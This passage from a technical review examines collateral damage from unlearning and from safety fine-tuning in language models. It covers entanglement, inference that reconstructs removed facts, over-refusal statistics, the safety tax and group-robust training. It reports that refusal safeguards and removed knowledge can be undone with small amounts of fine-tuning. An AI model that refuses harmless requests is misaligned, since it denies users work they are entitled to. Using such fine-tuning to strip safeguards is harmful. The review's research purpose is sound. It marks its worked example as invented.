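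On Llama-2-7B, hardness was about 50% higher when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set. The version of the algorithm that constrains the retain loss has a guarantee that depends on the accuracy of the linear approximation, and the loss still rose slightly until Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate.

### Earlier work on entanglement

Similar gradients are one sign of entanglement. Another is overlap between the model's internal representations of the two sets, which Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measure with the score

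$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}\lVert z_i-\mu_r\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}\lVert z_j-\mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac12\bigl(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\bigr)}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the representation of example $i$, and $\mu_r$, $\mu_f$ and $\mu$ are the average representations of the retain set, the forget set and all the training data. The score is high when each set is widely spread and their centres are close together.

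Zhao and colleagues chose forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores. Every unlearning method matched the results of retraining less closely when the forget set had a high score than when it had a low one. Methods that assign new labels did especially badly, probably because the wrong labels also affect close neighbours.

These comparisons used different images at each level of entanglement, so it was not the only difference. Zhao and colleagues also found that memorized examples, which a model gets right only if it has trained on them, are harder to unlearn. A fairer test would keep the data fixed and change the model.

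### Six models with graded entanglement

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, ran such a test. They controlled entanglement with selective gradient masking, a training method from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves a small part of each layer for one subject, here biology, and follows three rules:

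1. On biology articles, the whole model makes predictions, but only the reserved part learns.
2. On a random 10% of other articles, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
3. On the remaining articles, the whole model trains normally.

Shilov and colleagues then remove biology knowledge by setting the reserved parameters to zero. Wybitul and colleagues leave those parameters in place and use the method only to separate biology from other knowledge.

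The experiment used six models, each with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia text that was about 3.7% biology. Each model used masking for a different final share of training: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. On all three measures of overlap between representations, more masking separated biology further from other subjects, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to make each model unlearn biology. Weighted gradient ascent concentrates on tokens that the model predicts confidently and also trains on the retain set. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values. The third method was RMU. The table compares damage in the most and least entangled models after biology loss rose by 0.4.

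| Method | Damage to retained topics, most entangled ÷ least entangled | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 | about 4 times as high in the most entangled model |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3, within overlapping errors | same order as for retained topics, but errors overlap |
| RMU | about 4 | no clear order |

The adjacent topics were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. None of the methods trained on these topics during unlearning, and the topics suffered more damage than the retained ones. RMU damaged the retained topics about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization did, so a fourfold difference was small in absolute terms. Wybitul and colleagues think the differences on adjacent topics under RMU may have been too small to detect.

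The experiment rules out differences in data and unlearning method, but it does not isolate the effect of entanglement. Masking changes the whole course of training, and Wybitul and colleagues accept that it may alter other properties. It probably changes where the model stores biology knowledge, since it steers that knowledge into a few parameters. Retained and adjacent topics also moved further apart, though only a quarter to a third as much as biology and retained topics did.

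The results also look more like two clusters than a smooth scale, with one cluster at 40% masking or less and the other at 60% or more. They are still the best evidence so far that a model's structure affects collateral damage. The practical finding for developers is that separating a subject during training made later unlearning less harmful, whichever property was responsible.

### The reconstruction objection

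Protecting an adjacent group can also defeat the purpose of the intervention. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can infer the forgotten fact.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this into a definition. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts a model knows, $U$ the facts that unlearning removes, and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules for drawing conclusions. Unlearning a fact $k$ is deep only if

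$$k \text{ does not follow from } \mathcal{K}\setminus U \text{ under the rules } \mathcal{R}.$$

If a strict floor protects every fact in some chain that leads to $k$, no algorithm can satisfy both the floor and this definition. Better gradients or a more separated model would not help, because the two requirements contradict each other.

In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether related knowledge weakens forgetting. They invented 12 people with 10 attributes each, and wrote one target fact and one related fact for every attribute. For example, a patient's need for insulin points to diabetes. Llama-2-7B forgot the targets less well when it had also learned the related facts. Unlearning both sets together made it forget the targets better and left its general performance about the same.

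This supports the objection, but the test scored answers to direct questions without checking how the model reached them. The related facts may just have reinforced the targets during training. Unlearning the targets alone also removed some related knowledge, because the gradients overlapped. The *UIPE* method deliberately extends this effect, which a developer who set a minimum for retaining the related facts would count as unwanted damage.

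Forgotten content may also return through later training. Yoon and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless, loosely related text can bring it back. Both similar sentence structure and similar subject matter contribute, so removing protection from topical neighbours would only partly address the problem.

### How much supporting knowledge to remove

Removing everything that supports a forgotten fact can also destroy much of the knowledge related to it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this using relationships between Harry Potter characters. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny are siblings can still infer this if it knows that Arthur is the father of both.

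They compared three forget sets. The first contained 100 target facts, and the second added every supporting fact their search had found. The third added only a minimum cut, which is the set of supporting facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain found. Each fact's weight was the model's confidence in it. If the model were 90% sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 60% sure that he is Ginny's, the cut would remove the second fact.

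The table shows results for NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set. The chain score measures how far the supporting chains have weakened. Nearby retention is the share of questions about other facts within three links of the target that the model answers as it did before.

| Model | Forget set | Chain score | Nearby retention | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 81.6% |
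| Qwen3.5-27B | All supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 81.6% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 0.93 | 76.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | All supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.20 | 74.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | Minimum cut | 0.58 | 0.84 | 75.8% |

On Gemma, removing all supporting facts reduced nearby retention to about chance among the five possible answers. MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, so the average again failed to show a severe local loss. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage on both models, but on Gemma it also left many chains largely intact.

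Two features of the measurements favour removing supporting facts. The chain score does not require the model to infer the target, and it rises whenever the model loses a fact in the chain. Nearby retention excludes the supporting facts, which an adjacent group might well include, so the loss to that group could be greater than the table shows.

### Benign uses are concentrated there too

The reply to the reconstruction objection is that people with legitimate needs rely heavily on the same knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that knowledge for making vaccines overlaps with knowledge for making biological weapons. Knowledge of computer security similarly helps defenders and attackers. If these areas were left unprotected, much of the damage from unlearning would fall on medical researchers and security staff.

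A model can also keep a neighbouring field without recovering the forgotten one. When Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of the training data of models with 1.8 billion parameters, accuracy fell to around chance on two medical exams but only slightly on biology. But models this small can infer little. A more capable model could infer more about medicine from the same biology, so a retention floor that is safe for one model may not be safe for its successor.

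The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the developer is removing. Two family relationships are enough to identify a sibling, but general biology leaves out much of what a specialist knows. Facts that lead directly to a forbidden answer belong in the forget set, even if they look harmless alone. The case for removing a whole neighbouring field is much weaker and should rest on tests showing that knowledge of the field restores the dangerous ability.

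### Accepting a stated loss

The simplest response is to give the adjacent group a looser tolerance and publish the expected damage. This works with any trained model and stops a worst-case objective from putting all its weight on a group that cannot improve, but the model performs worse for the users of that group.

The formula for the minimum increase in retain loss gives a rough local estimate of this damage. At 20° in the earlier example, raising the forget loss by 0.05 raises the retain loss by at least 0.017, about a third as much. The developer has to keep measuring this ratio because the angle changes during training.

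Before accepting a loss, the developer should try more than one method, since the damage may come from the method rather than from forgetting itself. A method can also do little damage without removing knowledge durably. RMU did the least damage in the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, but Shilov and colleagues found that biology knowledge removed by RMU returned with one-seventh of the further training needed after gradient masking.

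### Narrowing the forget set

A narrower forget set reduces the conflict at its source. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used to find hazardous biology caught 98% of it, but only 44% of the text it flagged for removal was hazardous. Labelling smaller passages can help, as it did when Rathi and Radford filtered tokens instead of whole documents.

For individual facts, the minimum cut does something similar by sparing most of the supporting knowledge. But it can only break chains that the search has found, and confidence is a poor measure of a fact's value to users. The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average chain score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Hazardous fields have no comparable list of target facts, so developers would have to rely on narrower labels.

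### Separating the knowledge during pretraining

A developer who has not yet trained the model can train it to store the target knowledge separately from the start. Using models trained on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues compared gradient masking and removal with two data filters. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The masked model had a higher biology loss after removal than either filtered model, and its loss on the three neighbouring topics fell between theirs. Masking therefore removed more biology knowledge than the stricter filter while preserving more knowledge of the neighbouring topics. It needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

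Roland and colleagues instead add a small removable module for each sensitive field. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. With different modules switched on and off, this one model closely matched five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the computation to train. When half the training data had no labels, the modular model was as capable in the removed fields as a normal model 60% of the way through training. The figure for filtering was 85%, so filtering removed less of the ability.

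Modules also partly address the concern about benign uses, because the developer can switch virology on for approved vaccine researchers. Students and others without approval would still lose access.

The developer must choose the fields before training. Roland and colleagues tested only models of up to 5 billion parameters and measured ability by loss. They don't know whether later fine-tuning would preserve the separation. They also warn that if a dangerous ability overlaps substantially with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate the two cleanly.

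## Safety fine-tuning: which abilities it damages and whether robust training helps

Safety fine-tuning has no explicit forget set. The developer instead supplies harmful requests with refusals as the target answers, pairs of answers with the better one marked, or a reward for each answer. The retention term can stay the same, with a safety loss in place of the forget loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\; L_{\text{safety}}(\theta) + \alpha\max_g \Delta_g(\theta).$$

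The reference model is the model before safety training, since there is no forget set to leave out of a retraining run. Damage can also mean refusing to answer. A safety-trained model may refuse a question about yeast even though it still has the knowledge, whereas a model that has undergone unlearning may get the question wrong because it has lost the knowledge.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

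Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. XSTest, an early test for over-refusal, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless prompts that look risky.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and answered 0.3% of harmful ones unsafely. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.8% and 0.2%, so a model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests.

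The averages also hid differences between the demographic groups mentioned in the prompts. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about such groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. The audit tested finished models, so it can't show how much of the difference came from safety training.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) fine-tuned models that could already follow instructions. They trained them on refusals and harmless answers in many languages, mixed with general instruction data that served as a retain set, and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO). On harmful requests from HarmBench, translated into 60 languages, the share of unsafe answers fell from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama and from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo.

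The table gives percentages before training, after fine-tuning and after DPO. The matched requests keep the wording of harmful requests but fill in harmless details. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Matched requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 | 67.1 → 60.6 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
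| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 | 72.0 → 65.2 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 | 61.6 → 60.1 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |

Fine-tuning made Olmo refuse ten times as many matched requests but half as many OR-Bench requests, so the mean of the two refusal rates hardly changed, from 27.6% to 27.4%. A developer who put all harmless but risky-looking prompts into one group could therefore miss a large change. Apertus's general abilities also changed unevenly, with its MMLU score intact but its GSM8K score 12 points lower.

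### Losses in reasoning

Researchers call the loss of general ability from safety training the alignment tax, or safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study, which found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

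In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions, paired with either short refusals with a fixed, brief line of reasoning or answers with long reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
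| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then safety training, short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then safety training, long reasoning | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Fine-tuning on short refusals left the model worse on all three tests than it was before it learned to reason. The largest drop in points was on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. But the proportional loss was larger on GPQA, a four-choice science test where guessing scores about 25%. The model lost 69% of its above-chance accuracy there, compared with 47% on MATH500. On AIME24, which has only 30 competition problems, the model went from 12 correct answers to 4.

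Fine-tuning on the long-reasoning data lowered the GPQA score of another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect that the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Rewriting the short-refusal data to resemble the target model's own output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and reasoning declined more when the data were less like the model's own output. Developers can therefore avoid part of the safety tax by changing the safety data, without a new retention objective.

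Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, change the training step instead. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety loss and the mean reasoning loss. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the safety loss changes the reasoning loss by about $-\eta\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$, so it does harm when the inner product is negative. In that case, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

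$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

To a first approximation, this protects only the average. The gradient for a small group, such as code, can conflict with the safety gradient even when the average gradient does not, and the method then leaves the update unchanged. The average retain gradient in unlearning has the same problem.

Sun and colleagues also keep only the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the correction removes less of that gradient. This drops the examples that the safety step damages most, whereas a worst-case retention objective would give them the most weight.

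### Differences between languages

Safety training can also affect responses to the same request differently in different languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, models refused 4% to 9% of harmless control prompts, but Mistral refused 61.6% in Punjabi, the highest rate for any one model in one language.

A bad answer in a less common language may have another cause. *TukaBench* (2026) gave models harmless prompts in English and six African languages, and counted refusals separately from off-topic or incoherent answers. Models often refused about half the prompts, but the languages differed more clearly in off-topic answers, which were more common in the African languages. Training a model to refuse less would not fix the off-topic answers.

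*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested 23 languages and found that models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less training data, even though a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the models' internal activations.

### A test for lost ability

To find out whether an ability is gone or only unused, a developer can try to bring it back with a little training. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, did this with invented biographies. Applied to a group that has lost accuracy after safety training, the test has four steps:

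1. Separate refusals from wrong or off-topic answers.
2. Split the group's questions into two halves that share no facts.
3. Briefly fine-tune a copy of the safety-trained model on the first half, with correct answers.
4. Test the copy on the second half.

The share of the loss that returns is

$$\frac{a_{\text{recovered}} - a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}},$$

where $a$ is accuracy on the second half. A value near one points to a changed policy, since the model could not have learned the second half's facts from the first. A value near zero points to lost knowledge.

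In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on new people, and ended at about 20%. Fine-tuning on half of the old questions brought accuracy on the other half to 96%, so about 95% of the loss returned. (The recovered score required the whole answer to be right, while the others counted only its first token.)

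The test is less conclusive for skills, because training on half of a set of mathematics problems can teach a model to solve the other half even if it had lost the skill. A useful control is to give the same training to a model that never had the skill. If the safety-trained model improves much faster, it probably kept much of the skill. For s1.1-32B, the control would be the model before reasoning training.

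The developer should discard the copy afterwards, because small amounts of fine-tuning can also undo safety training. Zheng and colleagues reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0% by fine-tuning it on ten examples, then restored the rate to about 99% with ten others.

An apparent loss can even reverse without retraining on the old data. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented facts, then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers resembled only those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and later declined slowly. It collapsed because the old representations all shifted in one direction, and subtracting that shift prevented the collapse. The slow decline came from separate, lasting changes to each fact's representation.

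The shared shift arises when the new answers are concentrated in one region. Refusals usually are, because they repeat a few stock phrases, so safety training may cause similar temporary losses. Group DRO would then shift weight to a group that might have recovered anyway. The recovery test is therefore worth running before concluding that a group needs more retention data.

### Group-robust preference optimization

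When the damage is a changed policy, the developer can train directly on which answers the model should prefer. DPO does this by comparing a preferred answer $y^+$ with a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$. For a harmless request that looks risky, the preferred answer is the helpful one and the rejected answer is a refusal. The loss depends on the margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right], \qquad \varphi(m) = \log\bigl(1 + e^{-m}\bigr),$$

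where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training and $\beta$ sets the scale. The margin starts at zero and grows as the model comes to favour the preferred answer.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the mean of this loss with the highest group mean. They call the method GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of that name. If group $g$ has $N_g$ of the $N$ pairs and weight $q_g$, each step works as follows:

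1. Choose a group with probability $N_g/N$ and draw a pair from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q N\varphi(m)/N_g)$.
3. Rescale all the weights to sum to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the pair's loss, multiplied by $q_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size, as in the version of group DRO that draws from the pooled retain set. For convex losses, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, as it does in group DRO. This covers training only the model's last layer.

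Ramesh and colleagues tested a squared-loss version on Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Averaged over five runs, it improved loss and accuracy for the country on which the model did worst, compared with ordinary preference training. The weights rose for the two countries on which the model had started worst. The researchers expect little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

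In this experiment, the prompt names the country, so the model can learn a different answer for each group. Over-refusal is different because users do not label their requests as harmless. A developer can use the groups to set training weights, but the model has to recognise harmless requests by itself.

### Three levels of robustness in TPO

Group weights do not help if the prompts within a group change or some preferences are wrong. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) therefore allows for an adversary at three levels.

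At the preference level, the adversary may swap the preferred and rejected answers with probability up to $\rho$. Since $\varphi(-m) - \varphi(m) = m$, the worst case has a simple form:

$$\max_{0 \le \varepsilon \le \rho}\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\varphi(m) + \varepsilon\varphi(-m)\bigr] = \varphi(m) + \rho\max(0, m).$$

For $\rho$ between 0 and 0.5, this is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. If 5% of the labels may be wrong, the ideal margin is about 2.9, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

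At the prompt level, the adversary shifts the prompt's numerical representation within a small ball to raise the loss. This is a version of the Wasserstein ball and has the same danger near a boundary. If the representation of a harmless request moves far enough to match that of a harmful one, training will also reward a helpful answer to the harmful request.

At the group level, the weights can move only a limited distance from the groups' shares of the data. In the four-group example, a limit of 0.1 would let the adversary move 10 percentage points of weight from group A to group D. This would raise group D's weight from 3% to 13% and the objective from 0.0585 to 0.15, far below the maximum of 0.90.

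Each training iteration uses several steps of gradient ascent to find the worst prompt shifts, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and then updates the model.

Jian and Yang tested the method on preferences built from a dataset of emotional texts, which they divided into six groups by automatic clustering. The table shows Qwen2.5-0.5B's average and worst-group accuracy, measured as the percentage of cases in which it ranked the preferred answer higher. The methods in the middle rows each use only one level of robustness.

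| Training | No shift | Group shares change | Groups, prompts and preferences change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 / 77.8 | 81.8 / 76.2 | 82.6 / 76.4 |
| Groups only | 84.9 / 77.3 | 83.0 / 76.8 | 82.1 / 76.1 |
| Prompts only | 85.9 / 83.8 | 82.8 / 80.4 | 84.4 / 79.7 |
| Preferences only | 85.6 / 78.3 | 82.8 / 78.0 | 83.2 / 76.1 |
| All three (TPO) | 87.0 / 85.1 | 84.6 / 81.7 | 85.3 / 79.9 |

TPO improved the worst group without lowering the average. But group weights alone, which Jian and Yang describe as equivalent to the method of Ramesh and colleagues, raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points when group shares changed, and slightly lowered it in the other two columns. Robustness to prompts improved it much more. On Llama-3.2-1B, group weights alone stayed within a point of DPO throughout. Automatic clusters of emotional texts may not match the real differences in difficulty well.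 Neither experiment measured refusals, so whether group weights reduce over-refusal remains untested.

### Is over-refusal a group or a labelling problem?

Over-refusal is best treated first as a labelling problem, and then by treating harmless requests that look risky as a group with its own limit. Adding a few correctly labelled examples can bring much of the improvement. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 200 harmful requests, 200 plainly harmless ones and 100 harmless ones that looked risky. The table shows the percentage of requests in a hard subset of OR-Bench that the models answered after ordinary fine-tuning and after the paper's method, GOAL.

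| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.5 | 66.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20.0 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 62.3 | 58.1 | 70.1 |

Ordinary training on the added examples achieved about three quarters of GOAL's improvement on the two Llama models. On Gemma, it slightly increased over-refusal on this test, even though the labels were correct.

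Chen and colleagues explain this by the overlap between gradients. For a harmless request, let $g'$ be the gradient of the loss on a refusal, $g$ the gradient of the loss on the helpful answer, and $\bar g$ the mean gradient from harmful requests. A step of size $\eta$ on the harmful requests changes the model's log-preference for refusing the harmless one by about

$$\eta\,\langle g' - g,\; \bar g\rangle.$$

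This is positive when the harmful requests' gradient is more like $g'$ than $g$, which is what they observed on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Suppose that, per unit of weight, training on harmful requests raises the model's preference for refusing by 0.3 and training on risky-looking harmless requests lowers it by 0.5. If these groups have weights of 40% and 20%, the net change is $0.12 - 0.10 = +0.02$, and the model drifts towards refusing. Raising the weight on the harmless requests to 30% reverses the drift. A group weight could therefore help where correct labels are not enough, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. GOAL instead removes the part of the harmless examples' gradients that lies along the main directions of the harmful examples' gradients, and adds a loss that separates the two kinds of request inside the model.

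Using a group objective before checking the labels would be dangerous, because group DRO would keep adding weight to a group with wrong labels until the model answered harmful requests. In a small study by Neuwinger and colleagues, safety experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels on the matched requests. Their AI judge also rated about 20% of OR-Bench prompts harmful. If that is right, a model should refuse about a fifth of OR-Bench, and the rise in Llama's refusals from 4.6% to 24.8% may be partly an improvement. But the judge may be too strict, since of the eight models compared, one from the same family had the highest over-refusal on matched requests.

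A developer should therefore remove or relabel disputed prompts, then set a separate limit on refusals for each kind of harmless request. Olmo's results show why a single limit would be too coarse. Like a retention floor, a limit also stops affecting training once the model meets it. The developer should test each kind alongside closely matched harmful requests, because a model that answers everything never over-refuses.

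## Designing and testing a retain set: a worked procedure

Suppose a developer wants to remove hazardous virology knowledge from a language model while keeping medicine, general biology, chemistry and unrelated skills. This example and its results are invented, but the problem is real. After Li and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, its accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on college biology and 1.5 points on MMLU as a whole. They concluded that their method "unlearns too much".

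### Listing abilities and making a trial update

The developer first lists the abilities closely related to the forgotten subject that people still need, and who uses them. A list of school subjects would miss two kinds of question. The first is a harmless question in a prompt that also mentions a hazardous topic, which caused large losses in the tests by Ling and colleagues. The second is a question that only shares words with the forget set. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made models forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, then asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". Five of the six unlearned models answered wrongly or wrote gibberish. For virology, the shared words include "virus", "host" and "culture", which are also common in computing and the arts.

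The developer divides each group's examples into three parts: for training, for adjusting the weights during training, and for the final test. The developer then makes a small trial update to a copy of the model, like the one-step test of Dolgova and Stich, to see which groups are most exposed to damage. The trial should use the planned unlearning method, since different methods damage different groups. It should record loss, because such a small update changes few answers.

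| Group | Main users | Retain examples at the start | Rise in loss after the trial | Tolerated fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory virology | Medical students, public health staff | 0 | 0.060 | 8 points |
| Clinical medicine | Doctors, patients | 1,500 | 0.012 | 2 points |
| General biology | Students, researchers | 1,200 | 0.010 | 3 points |
| Chemistry | Students, industrial chemists | 300 | 0.004 | 3 points |
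| Harmless questions in a hazardous context | Laboratory safety staff | 0 | 0.045 | 5 points |
| Shared words, such as "computer virus" | IT staff | 0 | 0.015 | 4 points |
| Unrelated skills | Everyone | 17,000 | 0.001 | 1 point |

The mean rise in loss, weighted by the number of retain examples, is 0.0024. The rise for introductory virology is 25 times as large, but that group has no retain examples, so it does not affect the mean.

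### Adding examples and setting floors

The three empty groups need examples before training starts. Peleg and colleagues compared a narrow training set with a broader one that added closely related facts, questions of the same form and questions with shared words. Average accuracy on retained questions was 51.1% before unlearning. After unlearning with gradient difference, it was 23.8% with the narrow set and 45.2% with the broader one. With PDU, the broader set raised it from 39.5% to 46.8%. With NPO, the broader set lowered it by one point, but the model forgot far more. The broader set also included more ways of asking about the forgotten facts, so the retain examples may not explain the whole improvement.

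Adding virology examples could also teach the model what it is supposed to forget. Li and colleagues used Wikitext for this reason, after finding that their method worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. The developer could start with the biology retain set that they released but did not use, and ask an expert to check every virology example. The expert would keep an explanation of how vaccines work, for example, and remove a protocol for modifying a virus.

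The retain loss should probably compare the model's predictions with the original model's rather than with written answers. In tests with the narrow set, Peleg and colleagues found that methods that trained on written answers did more damage than methods that matched the original model.

The tolerances in the table reflect how important each subject is and what seems achievable. Medicine has a strict tolerance because a wrong answer could harm a patient. Introductory virology has a looser one because it overlaps most with the forget set. For training, the developer converts each tolerance into a maximum rise in loss. If accuracy on medicine falls by one point for every 0.03 rise in loss, a tolerance of 2 points becomes a maximum rise of 0.06.

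MMLU's virology questions are a poor basis for a floor. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, including wrong official answers in 33%, compared with an estimated error rate of about 6.5% for the whole exam. A model may give a wrong official answer because it has memorized the test, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean it has lost knowledge of virology. These errors are unlikely to explain a fall of almost 30 points, but they could easily hide a real fall of 3 points or produce a false one.

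### Training with adaptive weights

The training loss combines the forget loss, the mean retain loss, and each group's damage multiplied by an adaptive weight. In the pseudocode, `eps[g]` is the tolerance for group `g`, and `lam[g]` is the group's weight.

```
model = copy of original
lam[g] = 0 for every group g

repeat up to max_steps:
    draw a forget batch, a pooled retain batch, and a batch from each group
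    d[g] = loss(model, batch g) - loss(original, batch g)
    take a step that lowers
        forget_loss + alpha * mean_retain_loss + sum over g of lam[g] * d[g]

    every 50 steps:
        D[g] = damage on the validation examples for g
        lam[g] = max(0, lam[g] + eta * (D[g] - eps[g]))
        if the model has forgotten enough and D[g] <= eps[g] for every g:
            return model
        if lam[g] > cap[g] for some g:
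            stop and renegotiate
```

The mean term penalizes damage even in groups that are within their tolerances. The weights depend on validation examples because a model can do well on its retained training examples while losing accuracy on unseen neighbours.

At the start, the model still matches the original, so the retain loss has almost no gradient and forgetting dominates. Peleg and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the forget loss by

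$$s = \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert + 10^{-5}},$$

where $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients of the retain and forget losses with respect to the model's output scores. This takes little extra computation. It also changes the scale of the forget loss from step to step, so a developer who uses it cannot directly compare a group's weight early in training with its weight later.

### Renegotiating a floor

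If a group's weight keeps rising and its damage does not fall, the floor may be impossible to meet. The developer can slow down the forgetting, narrow the forget set, or loosen the floor at a stated cost. To loosen it, let $F(\theta)$ be the forget loss plus the weighted mean retain loss, and let $u_g$ be the extra damage allowed to group $g$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,u\ge 0}\; F(\theta) + \sum_g \beta_g u_g^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta_g(\theta) \le \varepsilon_g + u_g.$$

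The number $\beta_g$ sets the price of breaking a group's original limit. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) explains the general principle, which is to loosen a limit until the gain from loosening it further equals the added cost. Here the gain per unit is the group's weight $\lambda_g$ and the added cost is $2\beta_g u_g$, so

$$u_g = \frac{\lambda_g}{2\beta_g}.$$

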